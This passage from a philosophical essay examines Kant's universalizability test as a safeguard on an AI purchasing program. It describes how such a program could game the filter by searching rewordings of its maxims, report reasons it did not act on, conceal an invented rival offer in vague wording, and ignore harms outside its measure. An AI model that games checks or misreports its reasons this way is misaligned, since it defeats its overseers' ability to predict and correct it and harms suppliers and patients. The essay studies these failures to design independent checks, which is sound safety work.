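After 300 tries, the program has a 95% chance of finding a maxim that permits it to lie. If the filter wrongly passed a tenth as many maxims, the program would only need ten times as many tries for the same chance, which may take a computer very little time.

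The search also makes a pass weaker evidence that a plan is acceptable. Suppose the program considers 1,000 plans, of which 900 are harmless and always pass, and 100 are wrong. With one description each, about one wrong plan gets through, so roughly 0.1% of the approved plans are wrong. With 300 descriptions for each wrong plan, about 95 get through and 9.5% of the approved plans are wrong. Without the test the figure would be 10%, so the hospital gains almost nothing by using it.

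These results follow by arithmetic, but the 1% and the numbers of plans are invented. Singh, Olson and Sanwoolu do not measure how often their methods pass bad descriptions.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because it means that each new description has the same 1% chance of passing, however many have already failed. Real descriptions of the same act resemble one another, so a filter that detects the lie in one may detect it in most of the others. Suppose that 90% of wrong acts fail the filter under every description, while for the other 10% each description has a 10% chance of passing. The filter still passes 1% of bad descriptions on average, but 300 tries now produce a passing description for only about 10% of wrong acts.

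On the other hand, a program that learns from rejections can do better than the formula. If the filter rejects "I will invent a rival offer" but comes closer to accepting "I will mention market conditions", the program can keep the second phrase and revise the rest. Once it finds wording that the filter accepts, it can reuse that wording with the next supplier.

The hospital could allow only one submission for each plan, which would help if the program could not predict the filter's answer. But Kant's test is public, and an agent is supposed to apply it to its own maxims before acting, so the program can try 300 descriptions on its own copy of the test and submit the one that passed.

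The program can do all this without intending to. If its designers train it on how much it saves and whether its maxims pass, training will favour whatever combination of plans and wording scores well on both. The argument requires only a filter with exploitable errors and a system that searches well enough to find them.

### Stated reasons and reworded plans

O'Neill's answer to the liar was that only the maxim he really acts on counts. But the maxim a machine writes may have nothing to do with what makes it act. The purchasing program might choose a supplier because of the discount and report that it chose the supplier for having the best delivery record. Like the manager who thought he had dismissed a woman for lateness, it would then pass the test on a principle it had not acted on. The filter does not ensure that the process that chooses the supplier also writes the maxim.

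An experimenter can investigate this by changing one detail at a time. Suppose the program makes 500 choices between suppliers, and the experimenter runs each choice again with only the discount removed. If 200 choices change, the discount made the difference in those 200. If the program mentioned the discount in only 20 of them, its stated maxims left out a deciding factor in the other 180. These figures are also invented, but they show what evidence we would need. A plausible explanation from the program is not enough, because a good writer can produce one for either supplier.

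A second experiment would check whether the filter's verdict depends on wording. The experimenter would describe one plan in twenty ways without changing the facts, and count how often the verdict changed. The examples in the literature change the facts as well as the wording. Singh reports that early versions of Delphi, a system trained on people's moral judgements, answered that the user should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. Everyone's happiness is an added fact, though it plainly should not have changed the verdict. The excuses that Gemini gave Harry also added facts.

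Even a careful experimenter would need a view about which details of an act are relevant. "Murdering Jan" and "destroying a collection of cells" can describe the same event, so an experimenter might count them as two wordings of one plan and expect the same verdict on both. A filter given only the second description has no information about Jan, so if its verdict differs, the fault lies with whoever left her out.

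### Can a machine have a maxim?

Some philosophers would object that all this misuses the word "maxim", because Kant defines a maxim as the subjective principle of *willing*, and a machine may have no will. The central problem in White's *Autonomous Reboot* is a challenge that Ryan Tonkens issued in 2009, which asks for artificial agents that are rational and free in Kant's sense and also perfectly ethical, not merely reliable. The two demands are in tension because an agent that is free to choose its principles can choose bad ones.

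Sanwoolu agrees that AI systems are not moral agents, since they lack free will and do not give themselves laws, but thinks they can still follow Kantian principles. A child who tells the truth only because her parents forbid lying does the right thing before she understands why. We can also say that a sniffer dog has failed at its task without blaming the dog. On this view, we should constrain machines by Kant's test rather than hold them accountable to it.

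Hooker and Kim (2018) take a more favourable view in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They hold that actions are based on reasons, and that reasons have a conditional form that suits instructions to a machine. A rule such as "if stock is low, order more to avoid running out" looks much like a maxim with its three parts filled in.

But this works best for programs whose rules someone wrote down. A neural network has no line of code specifying when it will lie to a supplier. We can describe its behaviour by a rule, but several rules may fit the same behaviour, and the network need not follow any of them the way a cook follows a recipe. If there is no fact about which rule guides it, O'Neill's requirement to test the actual maxim has nothing to apply to.

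The objection is a good reason not to praise or blame the purchasing program, but it does not solve the hospital's problem, because the supplier loses the same money whether or not the program has a will. The hospital needs the maxim on file to predict what the program will do next. If the program's recorded maxim is never to invent offers, and it later invents one, the maxim was worthless as a safeguard.

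### Repairs under pressure

The repairs from the earlier debates mostly need to prevent mistakes when a person applies the test in good faith. If the writer of the maxim benefits when it passes, the repairs must also withstand a search for their weak points, and some do this much better than others.

A machine searching for a maxim that passes will soon find narrow or hidden conditions that get round a ban on names and dates or McCarty's appeal to publicity. Counting an act as permissible if *some* description passes is even worse, because the machine then needs to find only one.

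Herman's rules and Hoesch and Sticker's restriction to relevant properties work better if somebody else applies them. A hospital could give a second system the full record of the plan, including the messages to the supplier, and have it write the maxim without seeing the purchasing program's version. The second system should gain nothing when the plan goes ahead, so that it has no reason to hide the lie, though it may still overlook it. The purchasing program could then no longer improve its chances by rewording its submission. It could still try to change the record, for example by phrasing its messages so that the false offer looks like a vague remark about the market.

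*The Categorical Imperator* describes a computer game in which players supply actions rather than worded maxims. If a player lies, other characters begin to lie too, and they stop believing lies. A plan that depends on being believed then stops working. The game does not ask for the player's purpose, so the player cannot misstate it. But the program still has to classify each action, so the designers choose the relevant description when they decide that a remark counts as lying rather than as talking to a shopkeeper on a Tuesday.

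The check on actual maxims works better on machines because we can run a program again with the date changed, whereas we can only ask the man who lied to Flitcraft what he would have done on a Wednesday. We then don't have to rely on what the program reports, and we can catch conditions that someone added only to get a maxim through the test. The check is less useful if training has made the condition real. A program that has learned to lie only to suppliers whose invoice numbers end in 7 will pass, as the kleptomaniac does, because the condition is part of its actual maxim.

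The check also leaves out known side effects, which is a bigger problem with an optimizer than with a person. The man at the pump noticed the poison and kept pumping because his wage did not depend on it. An optimizer treats everything outside its measure this way. Suppose the purchasing program's measure counts only money, and its cheapest supplier sells contaminated saline. The program would have bought clean saline at the same price, so the contamination did not influence its choice and is left out of its maxim. To put it back, someone has to know that patients matter even though the measure does not include them.

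Parfit's formula depends on what everyone could rationally will, including the patients and the supplier. It would be hard to evade by adding details to the maxim, because no description of the false offer gives the supplier a good reason to accept it. But anyone applying the formula still needs to know that the offer is false and that the saline is contaminated. A hospital that wants to use it should therefore spend less effort on improving the purchasing program's maxims and more on independently checking what the program told the supplier and what is in the bags.
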